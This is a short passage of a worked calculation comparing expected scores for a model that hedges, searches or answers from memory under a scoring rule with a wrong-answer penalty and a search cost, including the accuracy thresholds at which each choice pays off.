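With λ = 3, h = 0.2 and c = 0.1, searching scores higher than hedging only if it gives a correct answer more than 82.5 percent of the time. At 90 percent, searching scores 0.5. At 80 percent it scores 0.1, so the model should keep hedging.

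Searching also scores better than answering from memory unless the model's chance p of being right is above s − c/(1 + λ), which is 87.5 percent when s is 90 percent. The model therefore needs less precise self-knowledge to follow a rule to search for every question in the category than to follow a rule to decline some of them. If the model would certainly have answered correctly from memory, hedging loses 0.8 points and searching loses 0.5, mostly because the search may lead to a wrong answer. Better documents would reduce the loss from searching to 0.22 if they raised accuracy to 97 percent, the figure in the invented test when the manual page came with the question.
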